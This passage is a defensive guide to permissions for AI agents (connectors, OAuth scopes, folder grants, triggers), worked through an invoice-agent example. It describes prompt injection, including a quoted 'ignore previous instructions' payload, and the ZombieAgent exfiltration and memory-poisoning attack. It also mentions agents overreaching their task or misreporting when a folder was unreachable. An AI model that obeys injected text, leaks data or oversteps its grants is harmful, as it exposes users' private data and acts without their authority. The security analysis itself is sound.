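# Granting AI agents access to connectors, local files, browser sessions and triggers

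## What an AI agent can be given access to

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, works towards a goal by choosing and using tools over many steps. With the right access, an agent can search a mailbox, edit a spreadsheet or fill in a form on a website, whereas a chatbot without tools can only produce text. Agents for office work include Claude Cowork, which Anthropic is now merging into the ordinary Claude app, and ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI launched in July 2025. Whoever sets up an agent uses separate permissions, often on separate settings pages, to control what it can reach. Each permission, called a grant, comes from a user or an administrator and lets the agent reach a resource or start work.

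*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Its example is a user who wants next week's weather forecast in a spreadsheet. The software around the model, called the runtime, waits for an event, which can be a message, a call from another program or a scheduled time. It then combines its standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, any stored information about the user, such as a location, and the user's request into one text. The model reads this text and returns a structured request, in this case a call to a weather service. The runtime makes the call and adds the result to the text. The model then produces its next request from the longer text, and the loop continues until the model signals that it has finished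 or the run reaches a limit on steps.

The model produces a request and the runtime carries it out, so the model never accesses a mailbox or spreadsheet directly. The people who build and configure the product can therefore check or refuse the request before the runtime acts on it.

Everything the agent reads also ends up in the same text as the user's instructions. Pirch and colleagues found this in all four of the open-source agents they examined, and they count it as a breach of the isolation that operating systems keep between processes. Hosted products also combine the two. Anthropic's safety page for its agent, *Use Claude Cowork safely*, describes a scan of outside content as it enters the model's context. Written instructions are a weak control for the same reason. An administrator can tell an agent never to send contracts outside the firm, but later text can override that instruction.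 Giving the agent no means of sending anything is a stronger control, because text the agent reads cannot add that ability.

### The four layers

An AI agent can be given four kinds of access. A connector links the agent to an online service, such as mail or cloud storage, where it reads or acts through an account that someone has authorised. A folder grant lets it read, and usually change, the files in a chosen folder on the user's computer, and some products also let it run or operate programs on the computer. Browser access lets the agent see and do much of what the user could on websites where the user is already logged in, because those sites treat whoever controls the browser as the user. A trigger starts a run of the agent without a person launching it. The trigger can be a schedule, an incoming message, an event in another system or a call from another program.

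A trigger can make an agent run while nobody is watching, though it doesn't give the agent access to any new data. Anthropic's scheduled tasks, for example, run even when the user's computer is off.

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files and networks the agent's code can reach, but it does not limit all four layers of access. Anthropic runs Cowork tasks in a temporary sandbox on its own servers, cut off from the user's home or company network. This protects the network from the code, but it does not stop the agent from reading or sending mail through a connector. Anthropic warns that isolation limits where the code runs, while the grants determine what the agent can read and do.

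### Reading and writing

Tools divide roughly into those that read and those that write. Anthropic counts looking through an inbox or taking a screenshot as reading; creating a calendar invitation, deleting a file, running a command and clicking on the screen all count as writing. Write tools carry more risk, because a wrong call changes something, and the change may be hard to reverse. They are also becoming more common. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, cite a study that found 177,436 agent tools from November 2024 to February 2026, with a rising share that act. (The study counted tools in public repositories, which is not the same as tools in use.)

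A tool that only reads the web can also send data out. To open a page, a browser sends a request to the site, and the address in that request can carry text, such as a bank account number or a price from a contract. Web requests are therefore outward actions, meaning actions that send data beyond the user or the organisation, as are emails and submitted forms. Read-only access is still a useful limit, but it does not guarantee that no data leaves. Surapani and colleagues treat both low-risk reads and high-consequence writes as needing authorisation, which seems right.

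### An agent for supplier invoices

Take a small firm that has an agent handle its supplier invoices. The agent collects new invoices, compares each with the supplier's contract, and writes to the supplier where the two disagree. The firm has set it up like this:

| Layer | Grant | What the agent can read | What the agent can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connector | Mail, read and send | The mailbox, including messages from suppliers and strangers | Send messages |
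| Connector | Cloud drive, read and write | The firm's contracts, which its own staff wrote | Change files on the drive |
| Local files | One folder on a computer | The files in it, including invoices that staff downloaded | Change those files |
| Browser | Any website, with a signed-in session at one supplier's portal | Any public page, and the firm's account on the portal | Click, type and submit forms |
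| Trigger | Every Monday at 7 | Nothing further | Start work without a person |

The supplier already has everything in its portal. The contracts are more sensitive because they contain prices and terms that a competing supplier would like to see. Each grant has an obvious reason, and a manager who reviewed them one at a time might well approve them all, but that review would not cover what the grants permit in combination.

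### Prompt injection

Some of what this agent reads is untrusted content, meaning text or files that an outsider could have written. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in such content, hoping the agent will follow them as if they came from its user. In an example from Anthropic, a user asks for a summary of their email, and one of the messages tells the agent to ignore its previous instructions and transfer $1000 to a certain account. The model receives that message in the same stream of text as the user's request, so it has to work out from the wording and context that the instruction carries no authority.

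According to Anthropic, such an attack can succeed only if the agent can both read information from outside the user's trust boundary (the sources the user considers safe and under their control) and take actions that could harm the user. The invoice agent's mail connector meets both conditions by itself, because any stranger can write to the mailbox and the agent can send from it. Surapani and colleagues describe inboxes in general as both something to protect and a source of hostile instructions.

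Anthropic goes on to say only that attacks become "more difficult" when one of the two conditions fails. This weaker wording is better, because an injection can do harm even when the agent has no write tool. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety document released with that product, lists three possible results of an injection: stolen data, actions the user did not intend, and a wrong answer. For example, a hidden line in a PDF could cause a read-only invoice agent to report that an inflated invoice matches the contract, and a bookkeeper who trusts the report would then pay it.

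It is hard to say how often these attacks succeed. OpenAI tested whether the model behind ChatGPT agent would ignore malicious or irrelevant instructions on web pages, and it ignored them in 99.5% of a set of synthetic cases. The figure was 95% on cases based on scenarios that human testers had found, with the agent using a visual browser. It fell to 78% for attacks that tried to extract data already in the conversation, and to 67% for attacks in which the agent would have had to fetch the data first. These results cover the model without the monitors and confirmation prompts around it, and the model is now more than a year old, so they should not be read as current failure rates. They do show that a model can score almost perfectly on one injection test and fail a third of the cases in another. OpenAI also expected a successful injection to do more damage than in its earlier products, because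 the new agent had more tools available at once.

Anthropic's current safety page describes the chance of an attack as "still non-zero" but gives no figure. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, ranked prompt injection first in the August 2026 edition of its list of risks for applications built on language models. That first place rests mostly on expert judgement. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that incident counts alone would have left prompt injection out of the top ten. OWASP's explanation is that teams work hard to block injection, so fewer clean cases reach public databases. This is plausible, but the public counts cannot confirm it. OWASP's practical advice, which does not depend on the ranking, is to assume that an injection will eventually succeed and design the system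 to limit what the model can then do.

### Mistakes, and other people's use of the agent

Access can also cause harm without an attacker. OpenAI treats the agent's own mistakes as a separate risk, such as buying the wrong product or typing private information into an online form. These mistakes can happen without untrusted content, so keeping it away from the agent would not prevent them. The invoice agent could misread an amount and dispute a correct invoice, or attach one supplier's contract to a message meant for another.

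Overreach is a variant of this in which the agent does more than it was asked to do. Anthropic tells users to watch for an agent that opens files or websites they never mentioned, or for a task that grows beyond the request. It also says they remain responsible for what the agent does on their behalf, including sending messages, making purchases and anything it does in a scheduled run.

A third problem arises when someone other than the lender uses the access. Suppose the invoice agent works through the bookkeeper's mail account, and several colleagues can give it tasks. Any of them can ask the agent what is in the bookkeeper's mail. The agent is then following a legitimate user's instructions with access that user does not have, even though it has made no mistake and nobody has attacked it. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* describes the same fault in a tool that should read only the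 current user's documents but connects through a privileged account with access to everyone's.

Computer scientists call a program in this position a confused deputy, after Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988). The paper recounts what Hardy calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, which translated users' code into a form the machine could run, kept statistics in a file in its own directory. So that it could do this, staff gave it permission to write to any file there. The directory also held the company's billing records. A user who had learned the name of the billing file told the compiler to write its debugging output to a file of that name. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write there, and the output replaced the billing records.

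Hardy concluded that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the user who started it and its own licence, and had no way to specify which to use for a given file. The code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when someone added the licence. To discover this, someone would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. Anyone who adds a grant to a working agent faces the same problem as the staff at Tymshare, because behaviour that was harmless before the grant may be harmful after it, even though the agent itself has not changed.

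Surapani and colleagues class prompt injection as a form of the same problem, in which an agent follows text from an email or a web page using the authority of the person who started the task. The comparison helps because it shifts attention from how easily the model can be fooled to the agent's authority, which limits what an attacker can do by fooling it.

### Least privilege and excessive agency

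Limiting that authority is an old idea. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) stated the principle of least privilege in the form that security courses still teach. Levchenko (2017) includes the original page in his slides for *CSE 127*. The principle is that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Saltzer and Schroeder say this mainly limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer programs to examine when someone suspects misuse.

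Under fail-safe defaults, a companion principle on the same page, access should be refused unless it is explicitly permitted. This makes set-up mistakes easier to notice. If an administrator forgets to permit something the agent needs, the work stops and someone soon notices, but if the administrator instead keeps a list of forbidden things and forgets one, the agent keeps working and the gap can stay open indefinitely. The invoice agent's browser doesn't follow this principle, because it can open any site.

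Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to an ordinary program. The model picks its tools during the run and may solve the same task differently each time, so nobody can list every step in advance. Narrow jobs make it easier to decide what access the agent needs. Comparing an invoice with a contract requires only read access to the contract, whatever steps the agent takes, but the firm has also given its agent write access.

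OWASP uses the term "excessive agency" for the weakness that allows damaging actions when a model's output is unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated, whatever the cause. It traces this weakness to excessive functionality, permissions or autonomy. Its example is a mail assistant meant only to summarise incoming messages. An attacker's email gets the assistant to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward what it finds.

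Excessive functionality means that the agent has tools, or functions within a tool, that the job does not need. The mail assistant's plugin could send messages as well as read them, and a read-only plugin would have removed that ability. Excessive permissions mean that the connected service accepts operations the job does not need. When someone authorises a connector, the service issues it a credential, or token, whose scopes set the kinds of operation it allows. With a read-only scope, the mail service would refuse a request to send even if the plugin had a send function. Excessive autonomy means that a consequential action goes ahead without independent approval. OWASP's remedy is for the user to review each draft and press "send". Further down, OWASP lists logging and limits on the rate of sending, which reduce the damage but do not prevent the fault.

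Excessive agency rose from sixth to third in OWASP's 2026 list. In the announcement (OWASP, 2026), Michael Bargury of Zenity, a security company that backs the project, called it the risk for which expert judgement most clearly matches the incident record. He has a commercial interest in the subject, but his claim fits the definition of excessive agency. Excess access lets injections, mistakes and borrowed authority all cause damage, so its place in the incident record does not depend on how often any one of them occurs.

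The invoice agent has all three excesses to some degree. Its browser is an open-ended tool, although the job involves only one portal. Its drive connector can change contracts that the agent only needs to read. It can also send mail to anyone without review. OWASP's remedy for the mail is to have a person press "send", but the run starts at 7 on a Monday morning, when nobody may be available to do that.

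## Connectors: whose account the agent uses and what it may do there

Before the invoice agent can read any mail, someone has to authorise its mail connector. Connectors usually use OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program limited access to an account with another company without sharing the password. The authorisation steps are much the same for mail, a cloud drive or a ticket tracker.

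### From the consent screen to the tool call

Suppose the firm's bookkeeper connects her own mailbox. She clicks "Connect" in the agent product, and her browser goes to the mail provider's sign-in page. Because she signs in there, the agent product never receives her password. The provider then shows a consent screen, which names the product and lists the permissions it is requesting, called scopes, such as reading and sending messages. When she accepts, the provider's authorisation server issues a token, which the agent product keeps. The token records her consent, the scopes and how long the permission lasts.

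On Monday the model produces a request to search the mailbox for new invoices. The runtime checks the request against the product's settings and passes it to the mail service with the token. The service checks that the token is still valid, that its scopes cover searching, and that the bookkeeper's account can open the mailbox. If all three checks pass, it returns the messages.

As Ibrahim and Li explain in *Overlaying Governance* (2026), OAuth scopes limit what a program may do for a user, but the service still decides whether to allow each request. A scope for reading files doesn't open a folder that the bookkeeper's own account cannot open. They criticize OAuth because a token's contents stay fixed once the server has issued it. The permission she gave for invoices also covers every other message in her mailbox, a problem that task-limited permissions try to solve.

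Consent screens can also offer little choice. In Microsoft Entra, which organisations use to manage Microsoft accounts, an administrator can only accept or cancel the whole request, according to OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*. To remove a permission from the request, someone must go back to ChatGPT and switch off every action that needs it, including actions in other Microsoft apps if the request covers several.

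### Where the Model Context Protocol fits in

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting agents to tools and data. A program called an MCP server offers a service's functions as tools, and an MCP client inside the agent product calls them. The maker of a ticket tracker can therefore write one server that works with Claude, ChatGPT and other products.

MCP uses OAuth for authorisation. WorkOS's *What is MCP authorization?* (2026) sets out the roles under the July 2026 revision: the MCP server holds the protected resource, the agent or its host application is the OAuth client, and a separate authorisation server deals with the user and issues the tokens. These tokens are short-lived and work only at the MCP server they were issued for. The Model Context Protocol (2026) specification requires each protected server to publish a description of itself, which the client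 must use to find the authorisation server.

An agent with ten connectors may deal with ten authorisation servers, so a client could mistake one for another. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) lists changes that make such mix-ups less likely. For example, a client must now check the issuer's identity whenever the authorisation response includes it, and it may not reuse one authorisation server's credentials at another. The revision also explains how clients can request refresh tokens, which let a product obtain new access tokens after the old ones expire. With a refresh token, an agent can still run unattended in October using the consent a bookkeeper gave in March.

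None of this determines how much access to give. Tabata stresses that the revision clarifies existing OAuth practice and adds no new authorisation concepts, and Ibrahim and Li find that MCP leaves OAuth's treatment of delegation and scopes unchanged. A connector can follow the protocol and still hold a token that gives access to the whole mailbox.

Some connectors don't require the user to sign in. For example, Claude can connect to a custom MCP server with a fixed key that it attaches to every request. Anthropic's *Use connectors to extend Claude's capabilities* warns that a custom connector with a shared credential can reach whatever that credential can access. Someone evaluating such a connector needs to find out what the key gives access to, because there may be no consent screen.

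### The rule for one connector

Several people set limits on a connector, often on different pages and sometimes in different companies' software. The limits combine like this:

allowed actions = what the account may do in the service ∩ token scopes ∩ administrator's settings ∩ limits set on this agent

The symbol ∩ means intersection, so the agent can take an action only if all four sets contain it. Both large vendors describe their products this way. OpenAI treats the provider's approval, the OAuth scopes and ChatGPT's action settings as separate checks, and Anthropic says that restrictions in Claude can only narrow what the source system permits.

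Say the invoice agent finds that a supplier has overcharged and tries to email the supplier about it.

| Limit | Who sets it | Setting | Does it allow this email? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The account | The firm's mail administrator | May send to anyone | Yes |
| Token scopes | Whoever consents | Read and send | Yes |
| Administrator's settings | The agent product's administrator | Send tool switched on | Yes |
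| Limits on this agent | The person who built it | Recipients in the firm's own domain only | No |

The email isn't sent, because a single "no" in the table is enough to block it. If the builder removes the domain limit, the email is sent, because nothing else in the table blocks it. If the administrator switches off the send tool, the agent can't email colleagues either.

The rule also helps when an action is unavailable, since the action may be missing from any of the four sets. OpenAI advises against broadening the provider's permissions or enabling unwanted actions just to make a control available. Widening all four sets until the error disappears can add excess access, which tends to stay because changing a policy in ChatGPT later doesn't withdraw consent that the provider has already recorded.

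The four limits differ in strength because different software enforces them. The mail service enforces the account's permissions and the token's scopes, while the agent product enforces the administrator's settings and the limits on the agent. Someone who steals the token can call the mail service directly and bypass the product's settings. So if an administrator blocks sending in Claude but the token has a scope for sending, a thief can still send mail even though the agent can't. Where a service offers a read-only scope, that scope is a better way to make a connector read-only than the product's setting, which can serve as a second barrier.

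Scopes are too coarse for some limits. For example, there is rarely a scope that lets an agent send email only to colleagues. A firm can set that limit on the agent, or it can ask its mail administrator to block the account from sending outside the organisation, if the mail system supports this. The restriction on the account is harder to get round because it still applies if someone steals the token.

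### Whose account

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* describes two ways to connect an app to a workspace agent, which teams build and share inside ChatGPT. With an end-user account, each person who runs the agent signs in as themselves, so a junior clerk and a finance director get different results from the same agent. With an agent-owned account, everyone uses one shared connection without signing in during the run.

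When the agent uses an end-user account, the permissions of the person asking are one of the four sets in the rule. They don't appear in the rule when the agent has its own account, because that account belongs to someone or something else. The clerk can then obtain whatever the shared account can read, unless another limit prevents it, which makes the agent a confused deputy like Hardy's compiler.

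Builders of agents for the chat service Slack must make every app connection a shared one. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) explains that this is because Slack cannot pause a run while each person signs in. If the builder connects a personal account, colleagues in the channel act through that account.

Suppose an agent in the finance channel uses the bookkeeper's mail account. If a colleague asks there whether anyone has complained about late payments, the agent posts an answer based on the bookkeeper's mail, and that answer may include a complaint that a supplier sent her in confidence. If the agent can also send mail, the colleague can have it write to someone from the bookkeeper's address. The mail service receives all of these as valid requests from the bookkeeper's account.

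The group of possible users can be large. A builder can have the agent answer every message in a connected channel, and OpenAI suggests using one to respond automatically in a public help channel. It recommends a service account, which belongs to a function rather than a person, for shared connections and warns builders about using their own accounts. Administrators can decide which roles may publish agents with shared or personal connections. A small firm would do well to limit that permission to one or two people.

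Claude Tag, Anthropic's assistant for Slack channels, is in public beta and has a different design. A member can use a personal connector from a channel, but only for their own requests. The first time a task calls for one, Claude privately asks the member for permission. If a colleague posts the same request, Claude offers to use the colleague's own connector. Work that Claude starts by itself never uses personal connectors. The sign-in problem that OpenAI describes therefore comes from how its product works with Slack, and another design can avoid it.

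Claude Tag can still reveal information to people who don't have access to the source, in two ways. First, everyone in the channel can read what Claude posts there, including results from one member's private mail. An automatic check looks for sensitive content before Claude posts, but Anthropic calls it "a screen, not a guarantee", and it doesn't account for whether the others in the channel have the same access as the person who asked. Second, administrators can attach a shared account to a channel, and Claude will then summarise documents from it for people who couldn't open them themselves.

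A service account can be safer than an end-user account. The bookkeeper's account may reach payroll, years of private correspondence and every shared drive, whereas a service account can start with access to one mailbox and one folder. A service account also makes the provider's records easier to read, because the agent's actions don't appear under the bookkeeper's name. And the invoice agent starts at 7 on Monday without anyone running it, so there is no obvious end user whose permissions should apply. A narrow service account suits this job, as long as everyone who can give the agent tasks is allowed to see everything the account can see.

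### Which actions

In Claude, an owner of a Team or Enterprise plan controls what a connector may do with an account by setting each tool, or each category of tools, to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". Anthropic gives two examples that closely fit the invoice agent: letting Claude search and summarise email but not send it, and read files in Google Drive but not create or edit them. The restrictions apply to the whole organisation, and members can't override them.

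"Blocked" prevents an action, whereas "Needs approval" holds it until a person approves it. The usefulness of "Needs approval" depends on whether that person reads the request, which is a question for the discussion of approvals. In training material for administrators, Anthropic recommends starting most groups with read-only connectors and adding write access only when a workflow turns out to need it and whoever is responsible for the data signs off. This order makes sense because removing access later breaks the routines members have built on it.

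OpenAI has separate approval settings for conversations and for workspace agents, which is easy to miss. In an ordinary ChatGPT conversation, OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists up to four options:

- "Always ask" requires approval for reading as well as for changes.
- "Allow read actions" requires approval only for changes.
- "Allow low-risk actions" lets ChatGPT approve minor actions automatically, while riskier ones may need confirmation or fail.
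- "Allow all actions" removes the additional prompts, though the standard selectors for a whole account or workspace don't offer it.

Workspace agents don't use this list. Their builders choose between "Always ask" (the default for write actions), "Never ask" and, for some apps, a custom setting. An administrator who has picked a cautious option for conversations therefore still needs to check each agent's settings, because that option doesn't apply to agents.

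An app can also gain new actions after the review. ChatGPT administrators can enable all of them, only those that read, or none. OpenAI notes that switching off new actions does not disable those already enabled. For an agent with a narrow job, leaving new actions off is the fail-safe default that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended.

### Constraints on requests

The invoice agent should be able to email colleagues but not strangers, and an on/off switch for sending mail can't make that distinction. OpenAI offers finer limits called Connector Action Constraints. A builder describes a restriction in ordinary language, such as sending only to one domain or reading only one Google Doc, and the software turns it into a rule for the builder to review. Administrators can set similar limits for a whole workspace. The three settings in Claude apply to whole tools, so they can't by themselves allow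 messages to colleagues while blocking messages to strangers.

Constraints limit what the agent can ask a connector to do, but they don't filter what it returns. In OpenAI's example, a builder stops an agent from searching email for the word "confidential". The agent can still search for "contract", and the results may include a message with "confidential" in its first line.

A constraint works well when the request contains the thing to be controlled. For example, the agent must name an email's recipient, so the software can compare the address with the permitted domain. A constraint on search terms gives little protection, because the request doesn't include the content of messages the agent hasn't yet opened. To keep material away from the agent, the firm has to limit what the account can open or use a control that works on the content itself.

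In Enterprise workspaces where content controls are available, OpenAI lets administrators allow or block whole shared drives in Google Drive, but not single folders or files. For Outlook, they can exclude messages with chosen sensitivity labels, but this control doesn't check for labels inside attachments. A firm that wants its agent to see only contracts would therefore need to keep them in a separate shared drive and block personal files through the separate "My Drive" setting.

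The effect of an empty list also varies between settings. An empty list of allowed shared drives blocks every shared drive. For Microsoft Teams, clearing the lists of teams removes the restrictions those lists imposed, and an empty list of allowed account domains lets accounts from any domain connect. Testing one permitted item and one restricted item after each change, as OpenAI advises, is the simplest protection against misreading a setting. The same test works for constraints.

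### Who authorises the connector

By default, an administrator makes a connector available and each member then connects an account. Anthropic describes this as three gates that must all be open, one for the organisation, one for the member's role and one for the member. Members complete the consent screen themselves and may grant more access than they need to.

The alternative is to authorise connectors through the organisation's identity provider, the system employees use to sign in to work accounts. The provider issues a signed statement about the employee, which the agent product exchanges for a token at the connected service. Carleton announced in *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (2026) that the MCP extension for this was stable as of 18 June and that its adopters included Anthropic, Microsoft and Okta. Parecki (2026), who works at Okta and co-wrote the underlying specification, says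 the Internet Engineering Task Force is still standardising that specification.

Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors* describes Claude's version as the first implementation. An administrator authorises a connector once, picks the roles that receive it and chooses the scopes Claude can request. The connector is ready when employees in those roles first log in. Removing a departing employee from the identity provider also removes their connector access.

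Anthropic's *Authorize MCP connectors for your entire organization* describes several details that weaken this control if an administrator overlooks them. Existing sessions last until the token expires or someone revokes it, so a departing employee's access may not end at once. If individual sign-in is switched on, Claude falls back to it when the central route fails. Members can still add personal connectors. Administrators can require a connector to use only the identity provider, and the benefit of central control depends heavily on that setting.

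The larger problem for the invoice agent is which connectors the feature supports. Anthropic's help page describes the feature as a beta and lists connectors such as Asana, Atlassian, Figma and Linear. WorkOS, which sells sign-in software, says the feature is generally available and adds Datadog, Notion and Slack. Neither list includes a mailbox or a general cloud drive, the two services this agent needs, so someone at the firm will have to sign in and read the consent screen.

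Central authorisation also makes it more damaging to accept too broad a scope, because an administrator's mistake exposes everyone in the chosen roles, while a member's exposes one account. It is still worthwhile for a firm with an attentive administrator, who can study the scopes properly when few employees will.

### ZombieAgent

In January 2026 the security company Radware published an attack on ChatGPT's connectors that it called ZombieAgent. The attacker sent the user an email with hidden instructions. When the user later asked ChatGPT to do an ordinary task involving Gmail, ChatGPT read the inbox and followed the instructions. Radware (2026) describes the attack as "zero-click" because the user never had to open a message or follow a link.

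The attack used two grants. The mail connector let ChatGPT read both the attacker's message and the private data, and ChatGPT's web tool let it send that data out through the addresses it opened, so it didn't need permission to send mail. OpenAI had already restricted how ChatGPT could open links, but Radware's *ZombieAgent* reports a way around the restriction. Radware demonstrated the attack mainly on Gmail and argued that an attacker could equally well use Outlook, Google Drive, Slack and other connectors, either to get data or to deliver instructions.

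In another version, Radware used a shared file to plant instructions in ChatGPT's memory, which stores information between conversations. ChatGPT followed those instructions in later chats, after the user had finished with the file. Radware also had ChatGPT collect email addresses from the inbox so that the attacker's server could email the same attack to each of them.

Radware reported the flaw to OpenAI on 26 September 2025 through Bugcrowd, a company that handles such reports, and Bugcrowd reproduced it four days later. OpenAI fixed it on 16 December, 81 days after the first report. Radware didn't explain how the fix worked, according to TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover*. Radware, which sells security products, claims in its announcement that attackers already exploit this kind of blind spot, but it names no victim of ZombieAgent.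 The case is good evidence that the attack was possible, but it doesn't show how often anyone used it.

Neither a read-only mail connector nor a limit on recipients would have stopped ZombieAgent. The connector would have correctly let the agent read mail and blocked it from sending any, but the data would have left through another tool. The firm would not have seen this on its own network either, because the activity ran on OpenAI's servers.

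### A stolen token at Vercel

The breach at Vercel, a company that hosts websites and applications, began with an AI tool from another company, Context.ai. In June 2025, Context.ai had released an office suite whose agents could act in users' other applications. According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), an intruder got into its cloud systems in March 2026 and probably took OAuth tokens belonging to some of its users. At least one Vercel employee had signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Context.ai says the intruder appears to have used a stolen token to enter Vercel's Google Workspace, the company's mail and document system.

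According to Vercel (2026), the attacker took over the employee's Google Workspace account, used it to get into the employee's Vercel account, and from there reached internal systems. These systems held customers' environment variables, which are settings that applications read when they start. The attacker decrypted the variables that customers hadn't marked as "sensitive". That label controls how Vercel stores a value, so a variable without it can still hold a secret. Vercel told customers to treat any passwords and keys in those variables as exposed and replace them.

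Vercel first identified a limited subset of affected customers and later a small number of further accounts, but gave no figures. It declared the incident closed on 16 October 2026, about six months after its first notice. Neither company has explained how a token led to control of the whole account. Narrower scopes would have given the thief less access at the start, but it is unclear how much of the damage they would have prevented.

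Neither company reports that a model misbehaved or followed a hidden instruction. The intruder used a permission that an employee had given to an agent product, after the product's maker lost control of that permission. The product's approval prompts and action settings would not have helped, because they don't apply to someone who uses the token from outside the product. Only two of the rule's four limits, the account's permissions and the token's scopes, could have restricted the intruder.

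One employee's consent was enough to give Context AI broad access, although Vercel wasn't a customer. Context AI says that Vercel's OAuth configuration appears to have allowed this. Anthropic and OpenAI offer organisations ways to stop work accounts from connecting to Claude or ChatGPT workspaces outside the company, but each company's controls cover only its own products. For other tools, an administrator has to use Google Workspace or Microsoft Entra to control which outside applications may connect.

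### Settings for the invoice agent

The firm therefore gives its agent a service account with its own mailbox, to which suppliers send their invoices. The token has scopes for reading and sending, and the administrator blocks deletion. A constraint limits recipients to the firm's own domain. If the mail system allows it, the mail administrator puts the same limit on the account, so the restriction doesn't depend on the agent product alone. The firm also needs to check for mailing lists with outside members, because a message to one can pass a domain limit and still leave the firm.

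The service account gets permission to view the one shared drive that holds the contracts. The token has a read-only scope if the provider offers one, and the administrator also blocks every tool that creates, edits or deletes files. An injected instruction then can't make the agent alter a contract to match a false invoice.

The agent can no longer write to the supplier when an invoice doesn't match a contract. Instead, it sends the bookkeeper a note with the two figures and a draft reply. She checks the amounts and sends the reply from her own account.

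## Local files and programs on the user's computer

The invoices that staff download are stored on an office computer, where the mail and drive connectors cannot reach them. An agent can work with them in four ways: through granted access to a folder, through code that it runs in a sandbox, through a local extension (a program on the computer that gives the agent more tools), or through computer use, in which it views the real screen and clicks and types on it.

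Different software limits each of these, so a tight limit on one may do nothing for another. In Claude Cowork, it works like this:

| Kind of access | What contains it | What the limit leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Folder grant | The desktop app allows only files in connected folders | Everything inside those folders |
| Code in a sandbox | An isolated environment with a list of permitted network addresses | Anything the code can do at a permitted address |
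| Local extension | Only the limits on any ordinary program | Files outside the connected folders |
| Computer use | A permission for each application | Whatever is visible on the screen, and links that open other applications |

### Folder grants

Anthropic's *Local access* explains that an agent with access to a folder can read, create and change files anywhere inside it, including every subfolder. That can include files the user didn't have in mind when choosing the folder. Anthropic recommends a dedicated working folder and advises against giving access to financial documents. An invoice agent needs financial documents, so a dedicated folder is more important for it.

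It has also become easier to connect too many files. Members have been able to connect their home folder or a whole drive since 4 September 2026, according to Harmonic Security's *Securing Claude Cowork* (2026), a guide from a company that helps firms secure such products. Some files stay off-limits, including server login keys and credentials for Amazon's and Google's cloud services. These exclusions wouldn't protect a payroll spreadsheet or passwords kept in a Word document.

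Suppose the bookkeeper connects her whole Documents folder because the invoices are in a subfolder. A hidden instruction in one supplier's PDF could then lead the agent to payroll files and private letters. If she connects only the invoice folder, an agent that follows the instruction can use this grant to reach only other invoices.

An administrator can restrict which folders people may connect. Anthropic's *Enterprise configuration for Claude Desktop* lists a setting for this called `allowedWorkspaceFolders`. By default there is no restriction.

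Some folders need only read access, such as one with a price list that the agent consults. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering post about the company's sandboxes and their failures, describes three modes for a folder in Cowork: read-only, read and write, and read and write without deletion. On the Enterprise plan, owners can also mark a folder "Read only" for the organisation, but this has several gaps:

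- It applies only to Claude's own file tools. In the part of the app for Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, commands and MCP servers can still change the folder.
- The app ignores it on folders that hold the app's own data, such as a home folder.
- If a policy on the computer sets the matching control, that policy wins, even if it is less strict.

Asking the agent to change a dummy file is a quick way to find out whether read-only works on a particular machine.

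An agent limited to one folder can also reach files outside it through a symbolic link, a small file that points to a file or folder somewhere else. A link inside the invoice folder, for example, could lead to payroll. The software has to work out where a link leads before it checks whether that location is allowed. Anthropic points out that doing these steps in the wrong order lets the agent get outside the folder.

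Write access carries a risk that outlasts a single run. Cowork can keep standing instructions for a folder, and Claude can update them during a session, according to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork*. Anthropic's engineers warn that an injection stored in a connected folder can load again each time the agent starts, much as Radware's attack persisted in ChatGPT's memory. An invoice containing an injection could therefore affect next Monday's run even after someone has deleted the invoice. Whoever maintains the agent should periodically check the folder's instructions for suspicious lines that nobody remembers writing.

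### One invoice in a cloud session

Cowork now runs most tasks on Anthropic's servers, while the connected folder stays on the user's computer. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* and Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on web, desktop, and mobile* together give the route that a single invoice takes:

1. The bookkeeper connects the invoice folder in the Claude Desktop app and leaves the app open.
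2. During a task, the model requests the invoice. The request travels from the cloud session to the desktop app over a connection that Anthropic manages.
3. The desktop app checks that the file is in a connected folder and that her permissions allow the operation.
4. If they do, the app opens the file and the session receives a copy of that file alone.
5. Anthropic's servers process the copy. The model reads the text there, and any code the agent writes to analyse it runs in a sandbox on the same servers.
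6. When the agent saves a result in the folder, that request goes through the app and the same check.

After the check in step 3, Anthropic holds a copy of the file that the user's computer no longer controls. Deleting the session deletes the copies, and Anthropic says it clears deleted tasks from its storage within 30 days. It doesn't train models on conversation data from Team and Enterprise plans. On personal plans, whether it does depends on the user's privacy setting.

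If the desktop app is closed at step 2, the session continues without the file. The invoice agent's scheduled task, which starts at 7 on Monday, will run even if the office computer is off, but it won't have access to the folder. The agent might then report that there are no new invoices when it couldn't check. The firm can leave the computer awake with the app open, and it should test what the agent reports when the folder is unavailable. Tasks started on the web or a phone can't reach the folder even with the app open.

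### What moved to the cloud in 2026, and what still runs locally

Anthropic launched Cowork in January 2026 as a desktop product. Its first version ran the agent's loop and its code on the user's computer, inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system). Only the selected folder and a settings folder were visible from inside the virtual machine.

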